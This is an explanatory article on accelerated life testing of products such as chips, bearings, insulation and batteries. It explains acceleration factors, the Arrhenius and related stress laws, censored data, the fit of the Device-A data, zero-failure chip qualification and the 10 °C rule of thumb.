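# Accelerated life testing and extrapolation from stress conditions to use conditions

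## What an accelerated life test is and the argument it rests on

In an accelerated life test, engineers run a product hotter, harder or more often than its owners will, so that it fails sooner, and then calculate from those failures how long it would last in normal use. Manufacturers test semiconductors, circuit boards, adhesives, electrical insulation, bearings and household appliances this way. The temperature, load, humidity and rate of use that a product meets in service are its use conditions, and the raised levels in the laboratory are the stress conditions. "Stress" here can mean heat, voltage or humidity as well as mechanical force. Engineers call the quantity they raise the accelerating variable.

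The method exists because products must last much longer than the time available to develop them. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must then work for 10 or 15 years. *Accelerated Testing of Tribological Components* (Lewis, Buttery and colleagues, 2018), a study of friction, wear and lubrication in spacecraft, says there may be too little time to test even a mechanism with a modest required life if the launch date is fixed, as on a mission to a passing comet.

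Testing more units under normal conditions adds little information, because most of the information in a life test comes from failures and good products rarely fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the precision of an estimate grows with the square root of the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Memory chips have failure rates of a few per million per thousand hours. At ten per million, a laboratory that ran a thousand chips for a thousand hours would see one failure in about a hundred such tests, so it would need to raise the stress to get failures to study.

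### Lives, survivors and causes of failure

Units from the same production line fail at different ages, so a prediction of life has to state what fraction will have failed by a given age. NIST gives the example of an automotive fuel pump whose life follows a Weibull distribution, a common model for failure times, with a scale of 8,000 running hours and a shape of 1.5. This shape means that the pump becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The fraction that has failed by t hours is 1 − exp(−(t/8,000)^1.5). A typical pump runs 800 hours a year, so about 30 per cent will have failed after five years, or 4,000 hours. The median life, the age by which half have failed, is almost eight years, but a tenth have failed after a little over two. A maker worried about warranty claims needs the two-year figure.

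Most tests stop before every unit has failed. A unit still working when a test stops at 1,000 hours is a censored observation, meaning its life is known only to exceed 1,000 hours. Leaving out the survivors, which are the more durable units, would make the product look worse than it is, so statisticians use methods that count each survivor's running time as a lower limit on its life. Engineers can also run the test until a set number of units have failed, but NIST notes that managers seldom accept a test with no end date. If technicians inspect the units periodically, they learn only that a failure happened between two inspections.

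Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic component, called Device-A, that shows how little evidence there can be near normal use conditions. Its makers wanted to know whether it would meet a failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at an ambient temperature of 10 °C. None of the 30 units tested at 10 °C failed, compared with 10 of 100 at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. So 132 of the 165 units were censored, and every failure occurred at least 30 degrees above the temperature of interest. The estimate for 10 °C had to come almost entirely from a curve fitted to the results at higher temperatures.

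What the curve describes depends on why the units fail. A failure mode is the way a product is seen to fail, and a failure mechanism is the physical or chemical process behind it. In some circuit boards, a conducting filament slowly grows across the insulation until it joins two conductors. The filament's growth is the mechanism, and the short circuit is the mode. A stray blob of solder could cause the same short circuit. Heat and humidity affect different mechanisms by different amounts, so NIST advises engineers to sort failures by cause before any analysis. When they study one cause, they treat a unit that failed from another as censored at the time it failed.

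### Ways of speeding up a test

Every accelerated test rests on the idea of cumulative damage. Stress in service causes damage that adds up over a product's life, and the tester tries to cause an equivalent amount in less time. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, sets out this idea in the 2022 committee draft of *Methods for product accelerated testing*.

The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. A machine that runs 16 loads a day reaches 5,000 in roughly ten months. The laboratory need not wait for half the bearings to fail, so it may learn something useful within weeks. This assumes that the bearing's life depends on the number of loads, and that a load does the same damage whether the next one follows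 an hour or several days later.

That assumption can be wrong. A toaster needs time to cool between slices. If it runs without a pause, it gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, and the extra heat affects how many cycles it survives. The test can also overestimate a product's life. For example, some copier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Products deteriorate while idle, too, and a washing machine that does 12 years of laundry in ten months is exposed to rust for only ten months.

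Experts disagree about speeding up bearing tests. Escobar and Meeker cite the statistician Wayne Nelson as saying that rolling bearings can be tested at three or more times normal speed. Lewis and colleagues are far more doubtful about oil- and grease-lubricated bearings in spacecraft. A change of speed alters the thin film of oil that keeps ball and track apart. Testers can in principle restore the film by thinning the oil with heat, but the calculation treats the oil as a simple fluid, and common space oils begin to turn solid under the pressure between ball and track. Oil also creeps away, evaporates and soaks into the cage that holds the balls. Lewis and colleagues conclude that in some cases nobody can be sure at the outset that such a test will be valid, even if the bearing reaches its target life. Their doubts come from measurements on the actual lubricants, so it is hard to rely on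 a general rule of thumb for spacecraft.

Engineers cannot shorten a test by using a part more often if it already runs day and night, as many satellite parts do, so they speed up the ageing itself. Higher temperature or humidity accelerates chemical processes such as the weakening of a glued joint or the growth of filaments in a circuit board. Stronger ultraviolet light makes paints and plastics age faster.

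Engineers can also raise the load relative to the product's strength. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it, and strength usually declines with age, so a unit under a heavier load fails sooner. Some variables accelerate failure in both ways. A higher voltage, for example, can speed up an electrochemical reaction and also push insulation closer to breakdown. Escobar and Meeker warn that in such cases there may be too little physical knowledge to justify any model.

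With any of these methods, the laboratory can measure decline instead of waiting for failure. In one study of light-emitting diodes (LEDs), a unit counted as failed when its light fell to 60 per cent of its initial level. No unit reached that limit during the test, so the analysts fitted a line to each unit's light measurements and extended it to estimate when the unit would fail. This gives more information from each unit but requires one more extrapolation.

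### Tests that predict life and tests that look for weaknesses

Engineers use "accelerated test" to mean two kinds of test. The first is a quantitative test, which they use to predict life at use conditions. They generally know beforehand which failures concern them and have some grounds, from theory or long experience, for a formula that relates stress to life. The second is a qualitative test, which they use to find weaknesses in a design or manufacturing process. The best-known example is the highly accelerated life test (HALT), in which engineers raise the stress step by step until a prototype fails, to find and fix the weak point.

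The international standard, IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), distinguishes the two kinds of test by purpose. A qualitative test checks that no fault is likely to appear during the product's expected life, while a quantitative test estimates how many units will have failed after a given time. A qualitative test cannot provide that estimate because, as Escobar and Meeker explain, engineers change the product in response to the results, so the data describe a design that is no longer for sale. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Through Testing* (2015), from a panel advising the US Department of Defense, goes further and says that HALT is not a form of accelerated life testing, despite its name.

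The panel also says that prediction works best when one failure mode predominates and depends on a single type of stress. This is usually true of components and seldom of whole systems.

### The extrapolation argument

The calculation at the centre of a quantitative test is one multiplication:

life at use conditions = acceleration factor × life at stress conditions

If the acceleration factor is 20, then 500 hours in the test are equivalent to 10,000 hours in service. This conversion is valid under what NIST calls "true acceleration", in which high stress produces the same failures as normal use, only sooner. The factor then multiplies every failure time equally, so if a tenth of the units fail by 500 hours in the test, a tenth will fail by 10,000 hours in service. Engineers can partly check this by comparing the distributions of failure times at different stress levels, which should have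 the same shape. A change of shape between 60 °C and 80 °C is a warning. Matching shapes are weaker evidence, because they don't show what happens at 10 °C.

Engineers cannot measure the acceleration factor directly, because that would require knowing the life at use conditions, which the test is meant to estimate. For the washing machine, the factor is the ratio of loads per week, 112 to 8, or 14. For heat, engineers test at several high temperatures, fit a law to the results and use it to extrapolate to the temperature of normal use. They usually choose the Arrhenius model, in which the rate of a process rises exponentially as the inverse of absolute temperature falls. The model's activation energy, a constant that electronics engineers state in electronvolts (eV), sets how strongly the process speeds up with temperature.

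The satellite builders would need an acceleration factor between 15 and about 22 to fit 10 to 15 years of service into eight months. A smaller factor is enough if they stop the test once a few units have failed and use a fitted distribution to estimate when the rest would fail, but then they are extrapolating in time as well as in temperature. R. A. Evans, whose notes on the subject Escobar and Meeker quote, considered factors of 10 reasonable and much larger ones mostly "figments of the imagination". He also argued that a manufacturer's need for a quick answer, and lack of any other way to get one, is no reason to believe the answer. The grounds for believing it must come from physical theory or from earlier evidence about similar products, because the test yields few or no failures near use conditions and so can reveal only gross errors in the law.

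The multiplication gives the right life only if five premises hold:

1. The constants are right. For a glued power component with a use temperature of 50 °C and a test temperature of 120 °C, Escobar and Meeker calculate a factor of 12.9 if the activation energy is 0.4 eV and 46.4 if it is 0.6 eV, so that 1,000 hours in the test could stand for a year and a half of service or for more than five.

2. The law holds all the way down to use conditions. Analysts of LED data once added a term to their model because it matched the high-stress results better, and the model then predicted that the diodes would fail sooner in gentle use than they had in the test.

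3. The failures seen under stress also occur in service. At the harshest setting in the LED study, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes, a new failure mode appeared, and engineers who included those results got physically impossible estimates of life at 20 °C and 20 milliamperes.

4. No service failure stays hidden in the test. Between 25 °C and 125 °C, by NIST's figures, a mechanism with an activation energy of 1.0 eV speeds up 17,597 times and one with 0.5 eV only 133 times, so the first could destroy every unit in the oven before the second, which might be what ends lives in service, had left a trace.

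5. The tested units and the assumed conditions match the real ones. Lewis and colleagues report that engineers who assume a space lubricant lasts as long in vacuum as it does in air or nitrogen would overestimate its life in vacuum by a factor of 5 to 10.

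## The acceleration factor and the laws used to calculate it

Engineers calculate an acceleration factor with a law that relates life to the stress they raise, such as temperature or voltage. A single factor applies to all units only if the stress shortens every unit's life in the same proportion.

### One factor for every unit

A unit that would last T hours at use conditions would last T/AF hours under stress, where AF is the acceleration factor and is assumed to be the same for every unit. Statisticians call this relation a scale-accelerated failure-time model. AF equals 1 at use conditions, and a value below 1 would mean that the test prolongs life.

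If stress divides every unit's life by AF, it also divides every quantile by AF. A quantile is the age by which a given fraction of units has failed. The median, for example, is the age by which half have failed.

The factor applies to times but generally not to failure rates. For a product whose life follows a Weibull distribution with shape 1.5, such as NIST's fuel pump, a factor of 10 on time multiplies the failure rate at any given age by 10^1.5, or about 32. Escobar and Meeker note that the Weibull is the only distribution in which a constant factor on time also gives a constant factor on the failure rate.

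Engineers plot life on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Dividing a life by AF moves it left by a fixed distance, log AF. If the lives at one temperature form a bell-shaped curve on this axis, a higher temperature shifts the whole curve left without changing its width.

Lifetimes follow a lognormal distribution when their logarithms form a bell curve. The distribution's parameters are μ, the mean of log life, which fixes the median, and σ, the standard deviation of log life, which measures the spread. In a scale-accelerated model, μ falls as stress rises and σ stays constant. If σ is 0.98, for example, a tenth of the units fail by 1/3.5 of the median life, whether the median is a month or ten years.

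If the spread of lifetimes changes with stress, no single acceleration factor exists. Suppose the median life is 1,000 hours in the test and 10,000 hours in service, but σ is 0.5 in the test and 1.0 in service. A tenth of the units fail by 527 hours in the test. Multiplying by 10, the ratio of the medians, gives 5,270 hours in service, but the true figure is about 2,780 hours. The factor of 10 is right for the median but almost twice as large as it should be for the early failures that matter for a warranty.

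Metal fatigue lives are often more scattered at low loads than at high ones. Escobar and Meeker fitted a model that allows for this to fatigue data on a superalloy, a metal made for high temperatures. The statistical evidence for a changing spread was weak, but they kept it in the model because it is typical of fatigue and because assuming a constant spread could overestimate life at low loads.

### From a reaction rate to an acceleration factor

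The Arrhenius model began as a description of chemical reactions. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius arrived at it by observation in the late 1800s. It gives the rate of a simple reaction as

rate = γ × exp(−Ea / kT)

Here γ is a constant that depends on the product, Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts, and T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1/11,605 electronvolt per kelvin. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

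To get from a rate to a life, engineers assume that a unit fails when the reaction has gone a certain distance, for example when a glue has lost half its strength. At twice the rate the unit gets there in half the time, so life is inversely proportional to the rate. Write U for the use temperature and S for the stress temperature, both in kelvin. Life at U divided by life at S equals the rate at S divided by the rate at U. The constant γ appears in both rates and cancels, which leaves

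AF = exp[11,605 × Ea × (1/U − 1/S)]

Escobar and Meeker show that the formula still holds when a reaction slows down as it uses up its material, as many do, because a hotter unit passes through the same stages in the same order, only faster. The formula does require a single reaction, or one slow step that sets the pace for the rest. Engineers can seldom confirm this, so Escobar and Meeker prefer to call the constant from a life test a "quasi-activation energy". ASTM, an international standards organisation, likewise warns users in its *Standard Guide for Statistical Analysis of Accelerated Service Life Data* (2019) not to treat the Arrhenius model as a basic scientific law.

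The glued power component, which Meeker and his colleague Gerald Hahn described in 1985, shows how the calculation goes. Its use and test temperatures, 50 °C and 120 °C, are 323.15 and 393.15 in kelvin, and experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. Dividing 11,605 by each gives 35.91 and 29.52, a difference of 6.39. Multiplying this difference by the activation energy and taking the exponential gives the factor:

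| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Test hours equivalent to 50,000 hours at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | 1,100 |

The acceleration factor depends exponentially on the activation energy, so for a rise from 50 °C to 120 °C, each extra 0.1 eV multiplies the factor by about 1.9. The starting temperature also matters, because the formula uses the difference between inverse temperatures, which is larger for the same rise at lower temperatures. At 0.5 eV, a rise from 50 °C to 120 °C gives a factor of 24.5, while a rise from 10 °C to 80 °C gives 58.

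Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

log(life) = constant + Ea × (11,605/T)

On a plot of log life against 11,605/T, the slope of the line is the activation energy. "Life" here can be any quantile. ASTM's examples include the time to the first 5 per cent of failures and the average time to failure. If the spread is the same at every temperature, the lines for different quantiles are parallel. ASTM advises testing at three or more temperatures, because two cannot show whether the relation is straight.

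*The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025), a paper on electronics for a neutrino detector in China, explains that people without measurements sometimes use a generic activation energy, such as 0.7 eV for diode-type semiconductors.

### Laws for other kinds of stress

According to *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026), engineers most often use the Arrhenius model for heat and the inverse power law for other stresses. In the table below, S is the level of the accelerating variable in the test, U is its level in use, and A is the Arrhenius factor for the two temperatures. Engineers take the constant exponents m and n from theory, past experience or the test itself.

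| Law | What the test raises | Acceleration factor | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyring | Temperature | (S/U)^m × A | Metal wiring in electronic devices |
| Inverse power | Voltage | (S/U)^n | Electrical insulation |
| Coffin–Manson | Size of the temperature swing | (S/U)^n | Solder joints in equipment that people switch on and off |
| Peck | Relative humidity, with temperature | (S/U)^n × A | Epoxy packaging of semiconductors |
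| Black | Current density, with temperature | (S/U)^n × A | Aluminium conductors in microchips |

The Eyring law comes from a physical theory of reaction rates and multiplies the Arrhenius formula by temperature raised to a power m. For wiring that runs at 90 °C and is tested at 160 °C, with an activation energy of 1.2 eV, the Arrhenius factor is 491 and the Eyring factor with m = 1 is 586. The practical difference is smaller if engineers estimate the activation energy from the test itself, because the estimate shifts to compensate for the extra term. Escobar and Meeker find that the Eyring law then gives a slightly smaller factor than Arrhenius when m is above zero. Most engineers drop the term because only a very large amount of data could separate m from the activation energy.

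Engineers use the inverse power law, in which life is inversely proportional to a power of the applied voltage, mainly because it has described insulation well in the past. The law also follows from assuming that the voltage ageing insulation can withstand declines as a power of time.

A laboratory ran one test of this kind on new insulation for the copper bars in electric generators. The design stress was 120 volts per millimetre, and the laboratory tested 75 specimens for 6,480 hours at five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre. By the end, 39 had not failed, including all 15 at the lowest level. The estimated power-law exponent was 9, so raising the stress from 120 to 170 volts per millimetre accelerated ageing by a factor of (170/120)^9, or about 23. The factor would be about 11 if the exponent were 7, and about 46 if it were 11.

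The Coffin–Manson law, first used for parts in the hot section of jet engines, gives a product's life as a number of heating and cooling cycles. Materials expand and contract in each cycle, and a wider temperature swing strains them more. The statistician Wayne Nelson suggests an exponent on the temperature swing of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around integrated circuits. Doubling the swing would therefore shorten the metal's life by a factor of about 4 and the plastic's by about 32, so a product that contains both has no single acceleration factor.

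Peck's law treats humidity and heat as separate influences on corrosion and similar reactions, and multiplies their effects. If the humidity exponent were 3, raising relative humidity from 50 to 85 per cent would cut life to about a fifth, and a temperature rise with an Arrhenius factor of 10 would bring the total acceleration factor to about 50. Black's law has the same form, with current density in place of humidity. A dense current pushes metal atoms along a conductor until gaps or bulges form, and heat helps the atoms move.

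Engineers raise two variables together to reach a useful acceleration factor without taking either one to an extreme. Peck's and Black's laws multiply the two effects, which assumes that heat has the same proportional effect at every level of humidity or current. Engineers have to check this assumption in the test, because whether it holds depends on how they measure the variables. For corrosion, it usually holds if they use relative humidity. If they used vapour pressure, which reflects the absolute amount of water in the air, heat and moisture would appear to interact strongly, because warm air can hold much more water.

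A power law can also correct the simple calculation for frequency of use when the rate of use affects how many cycles a product survives. Engineers can raise the ratio of the two rates to a power p, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates. With p = 0.8, the washing machine's factor would fall from 14 to about 8.

### Fitting the law to Device-A

Device-A, the electronic component with a failure-rate target for 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10 °C, shows how engineers combine a life distribution with the Arrhenius line. *Arrhenius-Lognormal Model*, a page on the engineering reference site ReliaWiki, lists every failure time. The test stopped at 5,000 hours, and the first failure came at 1,298 hours at 40 °C, 581 hours at 60 °C and 283 hours at 80 °C.

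Most of the heated units were at 40 °C, the lowest of these three temperatures. This agrees with the usual advice to put a large share of the units at the lowest stress level, where the extrapolation is shortest. *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing* (Liley, 2015), a master's project in statistics, repeats this advice. A smaller share of units fails at the lowest stress level, so more units are needed there to produce the same number of failures.

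*Arrhenius Accelerated Failure LogNormal Model* (2021), a worked example for the statistics software JMP, uses the same data. The analyst first plots hours against temperature on a log scale, then fits a separate lognormal distribution at each temperature to see whether the shapes are similar. The data cover most of the distribution at 80 °C but only its lower tenth at 40 °C, and no distribution can be fitted at 10 °C.

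Excluding the survivors would change the result greatly. The failure times alone average 3,458 hours at 40 °C and 1,282 hours at 80 °C, so the higher temperature would seem to shorten life by a factor of less than 3. That corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.24 eV and an average life at 10 °C of less than 9,000 hours. These estimates are wrong because they leave out the 90 units at 40 °C that were still working at 5,000 hours.

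The correct method fits the data from all four temperatures at once. It assumes that life is lognormal at each temperature, that μ lies on the Arrhenius line, and that σ is the same throughout. Liley explains that separate fits lack these last two constraints and estimate μ and σ independently at each temperature. The joint model has only three unknowns: the line's intercept, its slope and σ.

The computer tries values for the three unknowns and calculates how probable the results would be under each combination. A unit that failed contributes the height of the curve at its failure time. A unit that survived contributes the fraction of the curve that lies beyond 5,000 hours. The computer multiplies the 165 contributions and keeps the combination that gives the largest product. This method is called maximum likelihood. For example, if a trial line gave a median life of 5,000 hours at 40 °C,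 each of the 90 survivors would contribute one half, and the product would be extremely small. The survivors therefore shift the fitted line towards longer lives, even though their failure times are unknown.

Meeker and Escobar's 1998 textbook gives an intercept of −13.469, an activation energy of 0.6279 eV and a σ of 0.98, and ReliaWiki reproduces these values. The last three columns of this table follow from them.

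| Temperature | Units | Failed by 5,000 hours | Failures expected from the fit | Median life from the fit | Factor relative to 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 | 0.002 | 212,000 hours | 1 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 18,000 hours | 11.8 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 | 10.9 | 4,460 hours | 47.6 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 | 13.7 | 1,290 hours | 164 |

The expected failures are close to the actual ones at all three higher temperatures, so the straight line and the common spread describe the results between 40 °C and 80 °C well.

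### Reading off life at 10 °C

At 10 °C, or 283.15 K, 11,605/T is 40.985. Multiplying by 0.6279 and subtracting 13.469 gives a μ of 12.266, which is the natural logarithm of about 212,000 hours, or 24 years. The logarithm of 30,000 hours is 10.309, which is two standard deviations below μ, so under a normal distribution about 2.3 per cent of units should fail within 30,000 hours. About 0.09 per cent, or roughly one unit in 1,100, should fail within 10,000 hours.

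The estimate for 30,000 hours has more evidence behind it than the estimate for 10,000 hours. At a factor of 11.8, 30,000 hours at 10 °C are equivalent to about 2,550 hours at 40 °C, and by then 2 of the 100 units in the 40 °C group had failed. That is close to the predicted 2.3 per cent, so this estimate relies on the Arrhenius line only to convert from 40 °C to 10 °C. But 10,000 hours at 10 °C are equivalent to 850 hours at 40 °C, 210 hours at 60 °C and 61 hours at 80 °C, and no unit at any temperature failed that early. The figure of one in 1,100 therefore depends on the assumed lognormal distribution as well as on the Arrhenius line, and 135 heated units were too few to test the lower tail of that distribution.

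The 30 units that the laboratory ran at 10 °C contribute almost no information. Under the fitted model, the chance that all of them would survive 5,000 hours was 99.8 per cent. Their survival would not have been very surprising even if 9 per cent of units failed by 5,000 hours at that temperature, more than a thousand times the fitted share, because a group of 30 would still have about a 6 per cent chance of showing no failures.

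Survivors are more informative when failures were likely. SAS's guide *The RELIABILITY Procedure* describes a test of 40 specimens of electric motor insulation, ten at each of four temperatures from 150 °C to 220 °C. All ten specimens at 150 °C lasted 8,064 hours. If that had been the median life at 150 °C, the chance of all ten surviving would have been about one in a thousand, so the result is strong evidence that the median is longer. The fitted model gives a median of 47,134 hours at the design temperature of 130 °C. Liley analysed the same data with a program that appears to have entered temperature in ordinary degrees instead of inverse kelvin, and got about 34,200 hours, which suggests that the choice of law can matter as much as the data.

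The activation energy for Device-A is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.79 eV. The results determine the fitted line most precisely near 60 °C, so a different activation energy tilts the line about that point. If the spread stays at 0.98, an activation energy of 0.47 eV gives a median life at 10 °C of about 80,000 hours, with 16 per cent of units failing by 30,000 hours. At 0.79 eV, the median is about 575,000 hours and only 0.1 per cent fail by 30,000 hours. A maker could accept the device at one of these values and reject it at the other.

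That range still depends on the assumption that the Arrhenius law holds. Liley points out that confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the model, and here they include only the chance variation in which units failed and when. Testing more units at 40, 60 and 80 °C would narrow the interval but would not show whether the line stays straight between 40 °C and 10 °C.

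## Activation energy and the dispute over the Arrhenius model

In a test that uses heat, the most important constant is the activation energy. The engineers who tested Device-A could estimate it, though only to between 0.47 and 0.79 eV, because 33 of the heated units failed. Many modern chips go through tests in which no units fail, so engineers have to take a value from another source. Reliability engineers have argued for decades about how far to trust such values.

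### One number for many steps

In a one-step chemical reaction, the activation energy is the minimum energy the reaction needs to happen. Products rarely fail through a one-step reaction. Escobar and Meeker describe degradation as a process that may have several steps, in sequence or in parallel, each with its own rate and activation energy. The "quasi-activation energy" from fitting an Arrhenius line to failure data is therefore a single effective value that reproduces the combined speed of all the steps over the temperatures in the test.

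When the steps occur in sequence, the effective activation energy is that of the slowest step, but which step is slowest can change with temperature. Heat speeds up a step with a high activation energy more than the others, so the slowest step at 50 °C may be the fastest at 150 °C. The test then measures the lower activation energy of another step, which makes the calculated acceleration factor too small and the estimate of service life too short, and therefore conservative.

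When two processes damage a part at the same time, the error is in the opposite direction. If their activation energies are 0.4 and 1.0 eV, their damage adds up, and they do equal damage per hour at 90 °C, then the 1.0 eV process does 94 per cent of the damage at 150 °C but only 11 per cent at 55 °C. Engineers who tested at 125 °C and 150 °C would measure an effective activation energy of 0.94 eV and calculate an acceleration factor of about 340 between 55 °C and 125 °C. The true factor is 68, so the part would last a fifth as long in service as they predicted.

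Averaging the activation energies of different mechanisms does not help, because the mechanisms differ in importance and act on different parts of a chip, and because the acceleration factor depends exponentially on activation energy (Bensoussan, 2017, *Microelectronic reliability models for more than moore nanotechnology products*). Between 125 °C and 55 °C, a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.4 eV has an acceleration factor of 12, and one with 1.0 eV has a factor of about 500. The average activation energy, 0.7 eV, gives a factor of 78, which is too high for the first mechanism and too low for the second.

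### A test in which nothing fails

Chip makers usually begin with a qualification test, which a new design must pass before it goes on sale. *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), from the semiconductor industry's standards body, JEDEC, describes the usual test. The maker takes 77 chips from each of three production lots, 231 in all, and runs them for 1,000 hours with the silicon at or above 125 °C and the supply voltage at or above its rated maximum. The design passes if no chip fails. A worked example from the chip maker Texas Instruments uses the same numbers. JEDEC replaced the 2018 edition in 2022 and again in August 2025.

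Makers then convert "no failures" into a failure rate at 55 °C. They first assume that the rate is constant, so a chip is no more likely to fail in its ninth year than in its first. Under this assumption, 231 chips running for 1,000 hours give the same evidence as one chip running for 231,000 hours. If the rate is constant, the acceleration factor for time also applies to the failure rate, which was not the case for NIST's fuel pump.

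The next step is to find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible. If chips fail at a rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in 231,000 chip-hours is exp(−231,000 × λ). For a confidence level of 60 per cent, the analyst picks the λ that makes this chance 40 per cent. That is 0.916 divided by 231,000, or about 3,970 failures per billion hours at 125 °C. Dividing by the acceleration factor gives the upper limit at 55 °C:

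| Assumed activation energy | Acceleration factor | Upper limit at 55 °C, failures per billion hours | Service at 55 °C equivalent to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 330 | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 51 | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 501 | 8 | 57 years |

Texas Instruments uses 0.7 eV and gets 50.9. The test results are the same in all three rows, yet the highest limit is more than 40 times the lowest. Over ten years of continuous use, the limits correspond to about 2.9, 0.45 and 0.07 per cent of chips failing. The confidence level matters much less, since raising it from 60 to 90 per cent multiplies every limit by 2.5.

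Chip makers commonly use the middle row by convention. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* likewise uses 0.7 eV and 55 °C. In a support-forum thread titled *How was the activation energy of .7eV determined*, a customer asked Texas Instruments about the value, and the reply cited industry guidelines that semiconductor companies had developed together over the years. The shared convention explains why the value is common and makes it easier to compare different makers' figures, but it is not evidence of a particular chip's activation energy.

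When a test produces failures, engineers can match the activation energy to the failure mechanism. The chip maker Renesas uses a formula with a separate acceleration factor for each mechanism, so a corroded contact and a broken conductor each get their own activation energy. This requires someone to open the failed chips and find out what went wrong. If no chips fail, engineers don't know which mechanism would have come first, so they don't know which activation energy to use.

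The limit of 51 also depends heavily on the number of chips tested. If the maker had tested 2,310 chips without a failure, the limit would have been 5. Analog Devices warns that its formula gives artificially high rates when samples are small. NIST's figure for memory chips, a few failures per million per thousand hours, equals a few per billion hours, so a very good chip and one ten times worse would probably both pass with 231 samples. JEDEC says in the 2018 standard, and again in 2022, that projecting a failure rate usually takes more chips than qualification does.

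JEDEC also cautions that 1,000 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to about 9 years at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, which may be less than the application needs, and to only 1.4 years if it is 0.4 eV. If a chip's weakest point had an activation energy of 0.4 eV and started to wear out in the fifth year of service, all 231 chips would pass, and the calculation would still give a low, constant failure rate for any length of service. Testing more chips would not reveal the problem, because each of them would still have aged by only 1.4 years. JEDEC therefore recommends separate tests of the known wear-out mechanisms on the silicon wafer, and says that a higher voltage can further accelerate many of them.

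The acceleration factor depends strongly on the failure mechanism. For memory cells that lose data as trapped charge escapes from their insulation, the same JEDEC standard uses an activation energy of 1.1 eV instead of 0.7 eV, which raises the factor between 125 °C and 55 °C from 78.6 to 939.

By JEDEC's figures, testing 231 chips without a failure gives 90 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of such chips would fail the same test. This result does not depend on the activation energy, but the equivalent time in use does. It could be nine years or seventeen months, depending on the value assumed.

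### The rule that 10 °C halves life

Many engineers skip the activation energy and assume that every 10 °C rise halves a component's life. In a 2017 article in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, Ross Wilcoxon described searching the web for this rule. He found it in six of the first ten results, four of which explained how to use it and two why it was wrong.

The rule is the Arrhenius model with one particular activation energy at one particular temperature. Wilcoxon derives it from a value of 0.8 eV between about 75 °C and 125 °C, where the factor for 10 °C is roughly 2. Elsewhere the factor is different, because the same rise has less effect at higher temperatures:

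| Activation energy | Factor from 20 to 30 °C | Factor from 50 to 60 °C | Factor from 100 to 110 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 eV | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 eV | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

For life to halve exactly with each 10 °C rise, the activation energy must be 0.53 eV between 20 °C and 30 °C, 0.64 eV between 50 °C and 60 °C, and 0.85 eV between 100 °C and 110 °C. No mechanism with a fixed activation energy can satisfy this rule exactly in all three ranges. Small errors also compound over a long extrapolation. From 125 °C to 55 °C is seven steps of 10 °C, so the rule gives an acceleration factor of 2^7, or 128, while the Arrhenius model gives 78 at 0.7 eV and 12 at 0.4 eV.

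The 10 °C rule was rough from the start. The earliest version Wilcoxon has seen, in a 1968 proposal by the electronics company Collins Radio, said that a rise of 15 °C halved life. The proposal also said that cycling between the lowest and highest temperatures of the environment cut life by a factor of 8, a much larger effect than the one people remember. Wilcoxon also describes a study of heat pipes, sealed tubes that carry heat away from electronics. Its author found that they degraded as the Arrhenius model predicts, took this to mean that they followed the 10 °C rule, and published a guideline that other publications repeated. But the activation energy calculated from the original data differed significantly from the one the rule implies.

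Even a correctly measured activation energy can mislead if the mechanism measured is not the one that ends the product's life. Researchers tested a commercial memory chip, found an activation energy of 1.13 eV and concluded that it could run for 10 years at 85 °C. The Arrhenius model then gives about 280 years at 55 °C and 1,000 years at 45 °C. (Wilcoxon prints 3,800 and 1,000 years for 45 °C and 55 °C, but those are the results for 35 °C and 45 °C.) Something else will destroy the chip long before then, and the test does not show what or when.

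Batteries allow a direct check of the model because researchers can measure their decline at ordinary temperatures as well as in an oven. To find the shelf life of zinc button cells, an electronics company stored some at 23 °C and others at 60 °C. The cells lost 6 per cent of their capacity in two years at 23 °C and 7 per cent in 40 days at 60 °C. The loss was therefore 21.3 times as fast at 60 °C, which corresponds to an activation energy of 0.70 eV. When the third to fifth years at 23 °C were compared with days 60 to 100 at 60 °C, the ratio was 15.6 and the activation energy 0.63 eV. The 10 °C rule would have given a ratio of 13. The company had calculated its acceleration factor from the first period alone, which would have overestimated the later acceleration by more than a third.

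The researchers who analysed those results also repeatedly charged and discharged lithium-ion cells, eight each at 10, 25, 45 and 60 °C. At the three lower temperatures the cells lost capacity steadily. At 60 °C the loss was steady for about 250 cycles, then sped up sharply, and the eight cells began to differ widely from one another, which suggests that a different mechanism had taken over.

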